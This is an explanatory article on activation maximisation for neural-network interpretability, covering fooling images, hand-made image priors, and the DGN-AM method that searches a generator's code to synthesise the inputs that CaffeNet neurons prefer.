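# Using GANs and decoders to synthesise the inputs that neurons and layers respond to

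## Activation maximisation and why it needs a generative model

An artificial neural network is a chain of simple numerical operations whose settings, called weights, come from training on examples. Each neuron (or unit) combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and outputs a single number, its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer works on the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and each later layer works on the activations of the layer before it. In a network that classifies images, the last layer has one neuron per class, so the "candle" neuron should have a high activation when the picture shows candles. Neurons in earlier layers have no such labels. Training sets their weights without anyone deciding what they should respond to, so researchers have to find that out afterwards.

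One way to learn what a neuron responds to is to look for inputs that make it highly active. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace this idea to neuroscience in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain angles and positions. An input that strongly activates an artificial neuron is called a preferred input. The network under study is called the target network, and its weights stay fixed. In much of the work on images, the target is CaffeNet, an eight-layer classifier and close variant of AlexNet, trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

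### Picking an image or making one

The obvious way to get a preferred input is to run a large collection of photographs through the target network and keep those with the highest activations, often the top nine. This is easy and yields real pictures, but they can be hard to interpret. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a neuron that activates highly for a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The neuron may be responding to the mower, the grass or both together. More photographs from the same collection are unlikely to resolve this, because mowers and grass usually appear together.

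The training photographs may also be unavailable, and a substitute collection may lack the images most informative about the neuron. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) adds that nobody knows how many top images to keep, or how to work out what they have in common.

The alternative is to synthesise an image from scratch, changing it step by step to raise the activation. If an image made this way for the lawn mower neuron contains grass, that is better evidence that grass raises the activation, because nothing required the image to include it. This inference fails if something in the procedure adds grass to every mower. The essay *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that synthesis can separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause.

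One advantage of photographs is their variety. They show weak and moderate activations as well as extremes, while a synthesis run usually produces one extreme image. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. The synthesised image for one neuron contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of synthesised images, some without eyes, suggested that it detected fur texture instead. The dataset examples supported the second interpretation, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble dog fur. The two approaches therefore work best when each is used to check the other.

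### The search

Erhan and colleagues gave synthesis its standard form and its name, activation maximisation. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen neuron when the input is $x$. The task is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x),$$

the input with the highest activation. For anything but the simplest neurons no formula gives the answer directly, so the search climbs towards it by gradient ascent. It starts from an image $x_0$ of random pixels and repeats the step

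$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The derivative gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The step moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases the activation, with $\epsilon_1$ setting how far. Training a network uses the same method, but adjusts the weights instead of the input.

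Erhan and colleagues also held the overall size of the input constant, $\|x\| = \rho$, by rescaling the image after every step. Without some such limit, the weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ that a first-layer neuron computes could be increased indefinitely by making the pixel values larger. With the size fixed, the best input is $x^* = \rho\, w / \|w\|$, a picture of the neuron's weights. In deeper layers, activation is no longer a linear function of the input, and gradient ascent is guaranteed to find only a local maximum, an input that no small change improves.

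In 2009 this mattered less than expected. The target networks had three layers and were trained on handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) or patches of natural images (12 × 12 pixels). Nine searches from different random starts mostly ended on roughly the same pattern. The pattern found for one neuron mostly left the other neurons less active, and some of the third-layer patterns looked like corners or half-formed digits. But when Erhan and colleagues enlarged the patches to 20 × 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on a single maximum. They suspected that the method had worked because the data were simple.

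A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A search can maximise either the raw score or the probability. It can raise the probability of "ladybug" by lowering the scores of all the other classes, without making the image much more like a ladybug. *Feature Visualization* reports better-looking images from raw scores, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, chose raw scores for the same reason. The drawback of raw scores is that an image that maximises the score for one antelope, the hartebeest, will probably also raise the score for another, the impala.

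### Fooling images

For modern classifiers of full-size photographs, the plain search produces images that mean nothing to people. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used the term "fooling images" for unrecognisable images that a network classifies with near certainty. One of their methods was an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly mutates a population of images and keeps the highest scorer for each class. It took fewer than 50 generations to produce static-like images that a digit classifier labelled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence.

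ImageNet classifiers were harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image above 99%. When the evolutionary algorithm built its images from regular, repeating patterns instead of separate pixels, the median rose to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent on the pixels also reached 99.99% confidence, and most of the resulting images were unrecognisable. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the digit network up to 15 times with fooling images as an extra class, but the evolutionary algorithm kept producing new ones. Adding such a class to the ImageNet network did help, cutting the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

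A leading explanation for why activation maximisation produces unrealistic images is that a classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, but not $p(x)$, how likely the image is to occur at all. The classifier assigns every possible arrangement of pixels to some class, and the region it assigns to a class can be vastly larger than the small area occupied by photographs of that class. Gradient ascent moves deep into this region, and nothing in the formula steers it towards the photographs. High-frequency noise, meaning sharp changes from one pixel to the next, has a further cause in the network's construction. According to *Feature Visualization*, layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and the search adds these to the image.

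Fooling images are valid solutions to the optimisation problem, because they activate the neuron strongly. Some also contain recognisable features of the class. The evolved image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white ground, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. But fooling images do not show what the neuron responds to among the images it normally receives. To find that, the search needs some information about what normal images are like.

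### Penalties made by hand

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty $R(x)$ that grows as the image becomes less natural:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - R(x)\big).$$

Each step then also moves the image down the slope of the penalty:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

A prior is anything that makes the search favour realistic inputs, and researchers have designed many by hand. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used total variation, which discourages speckle by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Another prior blurs the image slightly at every step instead of using a formula for $R$. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several priors of this kind and obtained clearer images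 than earlier searches. Blurring reduces noise but also softens sharp edges, because both are high-frequency.

Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. A pattern that raises the activation only in one exact alignment therefore gains little over many steps, while a shape that works anywhere keeps growing. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's "tree frog" neuron.

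All of these act on small neighbourhoods of pixels, so they make colours more plausible and textures cleaner but do not improve the overall arrangement. An image for "bell pepper" may have pieces of shiny green pepper scattered across it and no complete pepper. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) describe ostrich heads without bodies. They explain that a gradient step strengthens the ostrich parts already in the image and also starts new ones elsewhere, because both raise the activation. A penalty on neighbouring pixels does not prevent a second head from forming.

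They tried to correct this by updating the centre of the image more often than the edges, and by starting from an average of 15 similar training photographs instead of noise. Both helped somewhat, but the second brings real photographs back into a method meant to do without them.

The scattered pieces have two possible explanations, which cannot be told apart from the image alone. The classifier may respond only to local parts, or the search method may be scattering them. A search that changes pixels one by one would tend to do this even if the classifier responded to whole objects. The 2014 experiments gave some support to the first explanation. When Nguyen and colleagues removed repeated elements from fooling images, confidence often fell, if only slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to the score.

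Zhu and Cangelosi's experiments show that the difficulty persists despite a decade of better methods. They described the image by its frequencies instead of its pixels, applied random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and ran 1,000 steps on each of four networks. MobileNet, the smallest, still gave clusters of repeated ladybugs and butterflies, which they attribute to its reliance on local features. ResNet50V2 gave more coherent forms under the same procedure, so the target network probably makes some difference, although the procedure may simply suit one architecture better than another.

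### Searching among codes

The hand-made penalties don't capture how the parts of a scene fit together. That would be hard to write as a formula, but a second network can learn it from photographs.

A generator is a network that runs in the opposite direction to a classifier. It takes a short list of numbers, called a code, and outputs an image. The space of all possible codes is its latent space. One of the two classic ways to train a generator is as the decoder of an autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $h$, which compresses an input $x$ into a code, and a decoder $g$, which rebuilds the input from that code. Training adjusts both so that $g(h(x)) \approx x$. When the code is much smaller than the image, it can't store every pixel, so the two networks have to exploit regularities in the data.

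A decoder can also learn to reconstruct photographs from the activations they produce in one layer of a pretrained classifier. The classifier serves as the encoder, and the layer's activations are the code.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns from real and generated images to estimate the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator wrong more often. As the discriminator gets better at detecting blurred textures and misplaced parts, the generator has to produce images closer to the training photographs. The two approaches combine well, since a decoder can train both to match the original photograph and to produce images that a discriminator rates as real.

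With a trained generator $G$, activation maximisation no longer touches the pixels directly. It searches for a code $h$ for which the image $G(h)$ strongly activates the neuron. Both networks keep their weights, and only the code changes. The gradient passes from the neuron back through the target network to the image, and then through the generator to the code:

$$\frac{\partial a(G(h))}{\partial h} = \left(\frac{\partial G(h)}{\partial h}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}\bigg|_{x = G(h)}.$$

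The second factor is the original pixel gradient, including its noise. The first factor converts this gradient into a change in the code and removes any part of it that no change in the code could produce.

Searching over a generator's code instead of pixels severely restricts which images can be found. In a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels, the size CaffeNet accepts, a pixel search can set 154,587 numbers independently. In the deep generator network method, which Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2016, the code has 4,096. The search can therefore reach only a small fraction of all possible images, and this fraction excludes most patterns of static. Changing one number in the code also alters many pixels together, in ways the generator learned from photographs, which makes it easier to change an object as a whole.

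The same restriction means that the search can find only the strongest activation among images the generator can produce. If a neuron responds most to something outside that set, the search will miss it. The generator may also add features that are common in its images, even if the neuron doesn't respond to them. *Feature Visualization* places priors on a scale from no constraint to picking real photographs. Learned priors are close to the photograph end and give the most realistic results but, as with photographs, some doubt remains about what in the picture the neuron responds to.

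### Maximising a neuron and decoding a layer

Generators and decoders also serve a second purpose that is easy to confuse with this one. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto on open problems in explaining AI systems, group "a decoder for layer activation" and a GAN for single neurons as synthesis-based explanations, and raise the same worry about artefacts for both. The grouping is fair in terms of technique, since both use a network to produce a picture from activations or codes, but the pictures are used to answer different questions.

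Mahendran and Vedaldi make the difference exact by writing both as the minimising of a loss, with the same penalties for unnatural images added. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the list of activations in a layer for the image $x$. To recover an image from the activations $\Phi_0$ that a particular photograph caused, the loss is the distance

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2},$$

which reaches its minimum of zero when the new image causes exactly the same activations. To maximise neuron $i$, the loss is $-[\Phi(x)]_i$, up to a scaling constant, and it keeps falling for as long as the activation can rise.

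Suppose a photograph of a dog on a lawn gives a neuron an activation of 4, and other images could raise it to 60. Decoding the layer means finding an image that reproduces the 4 along with the activations of all the other neurons. Activation maximisation instead searches for an image that gives 60, whatever the other neurons do and without reference to any particular photograph. If the decoded image loses the colour of the dog's collar, the layer may not have encoded it, since many different images can produce the same activations. If the maximised image has no collar, we can infer at most that this neuron can activate strongly without one. A single trained decoder can use a photograph's activations to reconstruct what the layer kept, and can also generate a preferred input from a code chosen by a search, though there is then no original to compare it with.

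## Searching a generator's code for one neuron's preferred image

Deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM), which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016, joins two trained networks, the classifier under study and a generator. They used an existing generator that Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had built to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's activations. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, warned against treating this generator as an ordinary GAN and skipping the details, because many of the results depend on how the generator relates to the classifier that supplied its codes.

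### A generator that inverts fc6

CaffeNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, fc6, fc7 and fc8. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from one patch of the image, while a neuron in a fully connected layer combines information from the whole image. Layer fc6 has 4,096 neurons, so it turns any photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, trained a generator to recover the photograph from that list. The generator's first three layers process the list as a whole, and nine more layers then build the image, starting from a 4 × 4 grid and doubling its width and height six times.

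The list doesn't record exactly where every detail was. If training penalises only differences in pixel values, the output with the lowest expected error is an average over all the places where a detail could have been, which looks blurred. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white stripes. If the stripes shift by one stripe's width, they look much the same to a person, but every pixel is wrong, and a plain grey image would have only half the error.

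Their remedy was to train with three losses at once. If $x$ is a photograph, $h$ its fc6 code and $G(h)$ the reconstruction, the loss for that photograph is

$$L = \lambda_{img}\,\|G(h)-x\|^2 + \lambda_{feat}\,\|C(G(h))-C(x)\|^2 - \lambda_{adv}\log D(G(h)).$$

The first term compares pixels. The second compares features computed by $C$, which is CaffeNet up to its fifth convolutional layer. That layer's activations change little when a detail moves slightly, but noticeably when an edge or a texture is missing. In the third term, $D(G(h))$ is a discriminator's estimate that the reconstruction is real, so fooling the discriminator lowers the loss. The weights were $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for pixels, 0.01 for features and 100 for the adversarial term. These weights are a poor guide to the terms' relative importance, because the first two terms add up errors over many positions and the third does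 not.

Dosovitskiy and Brox removed terms from the loss to find out what each contributed. Pixel loss alone gave blurred images. Pixel and adversarial loss together gave sharp images of the wrong objects, since any natural-looking picture that roughly matched the blurred image satisfied both losses. Pixel and feature loss without a discriminator gave noise, because many unnatural images produce the same features as a given photograph. Dropping the pixel loss made the least difference to the images, but training became harder to tune.

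They also measured the error of the reconstructions, on a scale where 100% is the average distance between two unrelated photographs. A generator trained on pixel loss alone had an error of 46% in pixels and 79% in features. With all three losses, the errors were 55% and 48%. Using all three therefore made the pixels somewhat less accurate but preserved the content much better. This suits activation maximisation, because a search for a neuron's preferred image needs a generator that draws recognisable content and has no original image whose pixels it must match.

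The discriminator averages over all positions in the image before producing its output, so it mainly measures whether textures and edges look natural in their immediate surroundings. Most of the information about the overall composition, such as how many objects there are and where they belong, has to come from the code.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this generator as not quite a true generative model. An ordinary GAN draws its codes at random from a fixed distribution during training, so any new code from that distribution should give a reasonable image. Dosovitskiy and Brox's generator was trained only on the codes of real photographs, without specifying how those codes are distributed, so there is no natural way to draw a new code and no measure of how probable a code or an image is. The generator still produces an image from a code unlike that of any photograph, but its training doesn't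 ensure that the image will look natural.

A reviewer asked Nguyen and colleagues why they had not used a variational autoencoder, which Dosovitskiy and Brox had also built. Training a variational autoencoder pushes its codes towards a known bell-shaped distribution, which would have given a principled limit on where to search. However, Dosovitskiy and Brox acknowledged that images drawn at random from theirs were sharp but lacked global structure, which the earlier pixel searches had also failed to produce.

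### The search

The search itself involves no training. It repeats a short loop:

1. Start from a random code $h_0$.
2. Pass the code through the generator to get an image, $G(h_t)$.
3. Pass the image through the target network and read off the chosen neuron's activation, $a(G(h_t))$.
4. Carry the gradient of the activation back through both networks to the code.
5. Move the code a small step in the direction that raises the activation, keep its numbers within limits, and return to step 2.

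Nguyen and colleagues state the objective as

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - \lambda\|h\|\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

The penalty favours codes with small numbers. Its effect is easier to see in a follow-up by Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, which gives an explicit update rule. Written for an activation $a$ and a step size $\epsilon$, it is

$$h_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,h_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t}.$$

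Every step shrinks the whole code by a small fraction before adding the change that raises the activation. This is equivalent to assuming that codes follow a bell curve centred on zero, with large numbers improbable. (Strictly, shrinking by a constant fraction corresponds to a penalty on the squared length of the code. The penalty in the first formula pulls towards zero by the same amount however long the code is.)

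The second limit is clipping. Activations in fc6 are never negative, because the layer replaces negative values with zero. Nguyen and colleagues ran ImageNet's validation photographs through CaffeNet, measured how much each of the 4,096 numbers varied, and kept each number between zero and three times its standard deviation during the search. This improved the images substantially. But clipping handles each number separately, so it doesn't exclude combinations that no photograph would produce, such as all 4,096 numbers at their upper limits. Nguyen and colleagues called clipping a primitive prior and planned to replace it with a learned one.

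For many output neurons, searching the code produced far more coherent images than searching pixels. The "table lamp" neuron gave a single, centred lamp with a base and a shade. Other neurons, including those for many dog breeds, still gave patches of fur with no complete animal. Nguyen and colleagues attributed this to the variety of poses in the training photographs.

They chose the weight of the penalty, the number of steps and the learning rate by trying random combinations and keeping those that gave the best-looking images, because the method is meant to produce images people can interpret. The realism of the published images is therefore partly the result of selection and can't count as independent evidence that the method portrays neurons correctly. They chose the neurons to show more carefully. The supplement has images for 120 output neurons picked at random, and the comparison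 with older methods uses the classes that appeared in the older papers.

The search maximised the raw class score, so images for similar classes could be hard to tell apart. The images for the Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable, but so were the training photographs that most activated the two neurons. In a preliminary test, maximising the class probability gave distinct patterns for the two elephants, though Nguyen and colleagues could not yet say what the patterns meant. Their 2019 survey recommends using the probability, or its logarithm, for finding what is unique to one neuron.

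### Codes from other layers

Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained a generator for each layer of CaffeNet, so Nguyen and colleagues could test the choice of fc6. They ran the search with the generators for layers 3, 5, 6 and 7, tuning the settings separately for each. The codes of convolutional layers 3 and 5 typically produced images with the same fragment repeated many times. The codes of the fully connected layers, 6 and 7, produced much more coherent scenes, and fc6 produced the best.

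This reverses the order found in reconstruction. When Dosovitskiy and Brox rebuilt photographs from their activations, the fifth convolutional layer gave nearly perfect results, with a pixel error of 43%, and the error rose to 55% for fc6 and 61% for fc7. The order differs because in reconstruction the code comes from a real photograph, so its thousands of numbers are already consistent with a single picture, whereas activation maximisation has to create the whole code from scratch.

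Nguyen and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why this is harder in the earlier layers. The first is that each number in a convolutional code describes only a small patch of the image, so the search has to adjust the patches separately, and the code doesn't specify whether the image contains one robin or four. The numbers in fc6 carry information about the count, size and position of objects, and changing them alters the whole picture at once. The second hypothesis is that convolutional codes are much longer, which makes a good one harder to find. Both could be true, and the experiment does not separate them because the codes that describe small patches are also the long ones.

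*Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) later compared the same family of generators by the activations they produced rather than by how their images looked. It replaced gradient ascent with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new codes from the highest-scoring ones, and tested all eight generators and a plain grid of pixels on neurons in early, late and output layers. Generators for the fourth convolutional layer and above reached similarly high activations, except the one for fc8, which did somewhat worse. The generator for the third convolutional layer also reached lower activations. For neurons in CaffeNet's second layer, which detect simple patterns, almost any generator worked, and so did the pixel grid.

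This comparison is some evidence against the hypothesis about length. If long codes were hard to search in general, the fourth and fifth convolutional layers should have given weaker activations than fc6, and they did not. The comparison fits the hypothesis about patches better, because a search can raise the activation by repeating a fragment without assembling an object. It isn't conclusive, because different things may be hard for a genetic algorithm and for gradient ascent, but it suggests that the advantage of fc6 is mostly in how the images look.

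### Recognisable images and strong activations

Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a neuron activated and how recognisable its image was. They report this in one sentence, without figures, but it affects how to interpret every image the method produces, because activation maximisation is based on the idea that the input with the highest activation reveals what a neuron is for. If recognisable images do not activate neurons more strongly than unrecognisable ones, making the images more recognisable has not brought them closer to that input.

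One reviewer pressed this point after reading the response to the first round of comments, asking how much more anyone had learned about these networks from Nguyen and colleagues' images than from older, uninterpretable ones. The older images might well activate the neurons more, because their search had fewer constraints. The reviewer pointed to research on grasshoppers, which found that the sound that most excites one of their auditory neurons is unlike anything in their natural surroundings. On this view, you can learn little about a neuron from its most preferred input, and its responses across the range of inputs it normally receives matter more.

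A search limited to the generator's images can miss the image that activates the neuron most, but it can still find a fairly natural-looking image that activates it strongly. For someone trying to understand how a classifier handles photographs, that image may be more useful than the unrestricted maximum, which is often a fooling image. It doesn't show how the neuron responds to weaker or different inputs.

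The same reviewer asked how the activations compared with those for natural images, and Xiao and Kreiman later supplied figures for the fc6 generator. Of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, the one that most activated CaffeNet's "goldfish" neuron gave an activation of 40.55, while their synthesised image gave 72.42. So searching the generator's code can produce images that activate a neuron more strongly than photographs do. The images may not show a recognisable object, however. The one for the "loudspeaker" neuron had features reminiscent of loudspeakers but did not depict a realistic one.

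### Other target networks

In the experiments so far, Nguyen and colleagues used CaffeNet both as the target network and as the source of the generator's codes. A researcher with a different network would want to reuse this generator, because training a new one takes a lot of computation. Dosovitskiy and Brox's training runs took 500,000 to a million steps, with 64 photographs per step.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the generator on an AlexNet that other researchers had trained on 2.5 million photographs from the MIT Places collection to recognise 205 kinds of scene. The generator had been trained only on ImageNet, where most photographs are of objects, but it still produced clear images for the scene neurons. Nguyen and colleagues note in the follow-up that these included ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas. The code seems to describe shapes and layouts that can combine into scenes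 the generator was never trained to reconstruct.

The generator also worked on badly trained networks. Nguyen and colleagues trained CaffeNet on only 10% or 25% of ImageNet, until it classified all of its training photographs correctly but only 20.2% or 31.5% of new ones. The images for these networks were still recognisable, but worse than those for a normally trained CaffeNet, which classified 57.4% of new photographs correctly.

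Changing the architecture reduced image quality more. Nguyen and colleagues tried GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, and ResNet-50, which has 50 layers and shortcut connections that let signals skip some of them. Both networks classify ImageNet photographs well, but the images were worse, more so for ResNet-50, whose design is further from CaffeNet's. One explanation is that the generator works better for networks that resemble the one it inverts. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the gradient may deteriorate as it passes back through so many layers, in which case the problem would be in the search rather than the generator.

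Their experiment with a video classifier was just as hard to interpret. This network processed video frames one at a time to recognise 101 human activities, and its images were decent but less sharp than those for the scene network. The difference could have come from its architecture, which was a heavily modified relative of CaffeNet, or from its training data, which mostly showed people doing things and were unusual for the generator.

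In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) tested the fc6 generator on five more ImageNet networks, the deepest with 269 layers. They chose 100 neurons from each of four layers per network and again searched without gradients. In almost every layer, the synthesised images typically gave higher activations than the best photograph in ImageNet. The exceptions were the early layers of two networks from the Inception family. A generator built from CaffeNet can therefore produce images that strongly activate very different networks, so it is unlikely that it was unable to do so for ResNet-50's neurons. The result does not decide between the two explanations for the loss of quality, though, because the study measured activation and not how recognisable the images were.

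One reviewer of Nguyen and colleagues' paper saw the dependence on architecture as a serious limit, because anyone who wanted the best images would have to retrain the generator for each new design. Another reviewer listed the dependence among minor concerns and worried more about applying the method to new kinds of data, which would first require a large trained generator for that data. In 2016 these existed only for images. Nguyen and colleagues agreed that a generator suited to all architectures remained an open problem. Without one, it is hard to compare two networks by their images, since a difference could come from the networks or from how well the generator suits each of them.

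### Hidden neurons

Output neurons have labels, so we know roughly what their images should show. The method could tell us something new about hidden neurons, which are in the layers before the output. They are also a harder test, because the generator learned to produce complete photographs, while many hidden neurons respond to a corner, a texture or some mixture that is not an object.

Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM to synthesise images for neurons in all eight layers of CaffeNet, and compared them with images from their earlier multifaceted method, which used hand-made priors and started from averages of real photographs. The two methods often showed the same feature for a given neuron. DGN-AM produced more realistic colours and textures without starting from photographs.

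For several neurons in layers 4 to 6 that respond to human or animal faces, DGN-AM produced less clear images than the older method. The reason is unclear, but the failure matters because face neurons are a well-known finding in CaffeNet, where earlier work had identified one that responds to both human and lion faces. A researcher who relied on DGN-AM alone could miss what such a neuron detects, so an unclear image is weak evidence that a neuron has no clear function.

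They made a second comparison on the fifth layer of the scene network. Bolei Zhou and colleagues had already studied these neurons by sliding a patch over real photographs and recording where it made the activation drop. People then looked at those regions and gave each neuron a label. The synthesised images generally matched these labels, including those for water towers and fountains, although the search had used no photographs of scenes. The images for a neuron labelled as a television screen detector also showed people on the screen. This agreement is stronger evidence than the comparison on CaffeNet, because Zhou's method does not use synthesised images.

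In the fully connected layers of the same network, the images seemed to blend several objects, as they had in earlier work on CaffeNet. One reviewer of Nguyen and colleagues' paper found the images for intermediate layers as hard to interpret as those of the older method, and saw no evidence of progress on the neurons that most need explaining. The reviewer admitted that this judgement was subjective, and the opposite judgement was too, because nobody had yet measured what people could learn from either set of images.

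### Two neurons at once

The same search can look for an image that activates two neurons together. The obvious way is to maximise the sum of their activations, $a_1 + a_2$, but Nguyen and colleagues found that one neuron often took over. If "bell pepper" is easier to activate than "candle", the search can raise the sum by improving the pepper alone, and it ends with a picture of a pepper and no candles. They added a term that penalises any difference between the two activations:

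$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a_1(G(h)) + a_2(G(h)) - \lambda\|h\| - \gamma\,|a_1(G(h)) - a_2(G(h))|\big).$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search favours balance. Suppose the pepper neuron is more active than the candle neuron. Raising the pepper neuron's activation by one unit adds one to the sum but also adds $\gamma$ to the penalty, for a net gain of $1-\gamma$. Raising the candle neuron's activation by one unit adds one to the sum and reduces the penalty by $\gamma$, for a net gain of $1+\gamma$. When $\gamma = 1$, the sum minus the penalty equals twice the smaller activation, so raising only the larger one gains nothing.

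Nguyen and colleagues combined many classes with the brambling, a small finch, and the results varied with the pair. Adding "goldfish" gave a red brambling, and adding "gazelle" gave one with horns. With "dining table", the two objects stayed separate, and the bird sat on the table. The researchers presented these images partly as art, but also as a way to find preferred inputs that a search for one neuron would miss, since such searches tend to return much the same picture each time.

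Maximising the "American lobster" and "candle" neurons together produced an image of people eating a lobster from a plate, and maximising "prison" with "candle" produced a prison at night. The dinner scene suggests that the lobster neuron responds to cooked lobster as well as to the live animal. But the candle neuron alone may account for the dinner table, with the lobster merely placed on it, so the evidence is not firm. A simple check would be to measure the lobster neuron's response to photographs of cooked lobster without candles.

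## Whether the images show the neuron or the generator

The cooked lobster is one of several discoveries Nguyen and colleagues made by looking at the images. They saw people on the screens in the images for the scene network's television neuron, and concluded that the neuron responds to people on television as well as to the screens.

They also followed neurons through training by saving a copy of CaffeNet every 10,000 steps and synthesising images for each copy. Early in training, the images for the "swimming trunks" neuron showed people against a blue ocean. By about 300,000 steps, they showed the trunks themselves. The network had apparently learned to recognise the usual surroundings of swimming trunks before the trunks.

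Nguyen and colleagues also studied LRCN, a video classifier that combines a convolutional network, which processes each frame, with a recurrent network, which can carry information from one frame to the next. They synthesised a 160-frame video for each activity LRCN recognises, but the frames did not form a continuous sequence. The basketball video, for example, looked like a set of unrelated moments. This suggested that the classifier ignored the order of the frames, but the generator could also have been the cause, because it produces one still image at a time and was not trained to make successive frames consistent. The researchers then shuffled the frames of real videos, and the classifier's decisions hardly changed.

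In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar case with an image-captioning network. They searched for images that would make it output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network's caption still mentioned a bird, so it had probably learned to infer birds from branches.

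The survey also suggests using the images to find programming errors. Suppose an error swaps the colour channels of every photograph before it reaches the network. The network can learn from the miscoloured photographs, so the error may not show up in its accuracy or in a heatmap of the pixels that influenced a decision. It would show up in synthesised images, which would have the wrong colours.

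Tests on real inputs confirmed the findings about videos and captions, so those findings no longer depend on the synthesised images. Only the synthesised images support the findings about television and swimming trunks. The generator learned from ImageNet photographs, and if those often show people on screens and swimmers by the sea, it could have added the people and the sea itself. This is less likely for the swimming trunks, because the ocean disappeared as the network trained, while the generator stayed the same. But the generator may fill in more of the picture when a neuron is undertrained.

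### A neuron with two inputs

A very small example shows how a generator can mislead. Take an image with only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where positive values are brighter than mid-grey and negative values are darker. The neuron computes

$$a = 3x_1 - x_2,$$

so brightening the first pixel raises its activation and brightening the second lowers it. As in Erhan and colleagues' method, we limit the size of the input, here to a length of at most 1. The best image then points in the same direction as the weights:

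$$x^* = \frac{(3,-1)}{\sqrt{10}} \approx (0.95,\,-0.32), \qquad a = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16.$$

It has a bright pixel next to a slightly dark one, which is an accurate picture of what the neuron responds to.

Now suppose we search with a generator that can only draw images whose two pixels are equal, $G(h) = (h, h)$. The activation becomes $3h - h = 2h$. The length limit allows $h$ to reach $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the search returns $(0.71, 0.71)$, with an activation of 1.41. The second pixel inhibits the neuron, and setting it to mid-grey would raise the activation to 2.12. But someone looking only at this image would think that the neuron responds to two bright pixels.

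A better search wouldn't help. A different neuron that computes $x_1 + x_2$ also has an activation of $2h$ on every image this generator can produce. The second pixel excites this neuron and inhibits the original one, but we can't distinguish them using this generator's images.

A generator that can't draw a lawn mower without grass will put grass in the images for a neuron that responds to lawn mowers, even if the grass slightly lowers the activation.

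A generator can also leave out something the neuron responds to. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compared photographs of churches with the output of a GAN trained on them, and found that people, cars and fences took up fewer pixels in the generated images. The GAN left these objects out rather than drawing them badly, and the remaining scene still looked good, so a viewer could not tell from the image that anything was missing. The generator in DGN-AM is probably less prone to this, because its training penalised differences from particular photographs as well as unrealistic output.

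### Networks trained on altered photographs

To find out how much of an image comes from the generator, one can keep the generator fixed and change what the neuron has learned. Nguyen and colleagues did this by training three new networks, each with 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 classes were the ordinary ImageNet ones. The other 1,000 contained ImageNet photographs altered in one of three ways:

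- For the first network, they cut each photograph into quarters and put the quarters back together in random order.
- For the second, they swapped the colour channels, so that red, green and blue values became blue, red and green.
- For the third, they blurred the photographs.

They then used the same fc6 generator to synthesise images for both halves of each network. The images for the ordinary classes often had coherent objects, realistic colours and sharp detail. For the altered classes, the first network gave cut-up objects, the second gave images in the swapped colours, and the third gave objects whose fine detail was often washed out.

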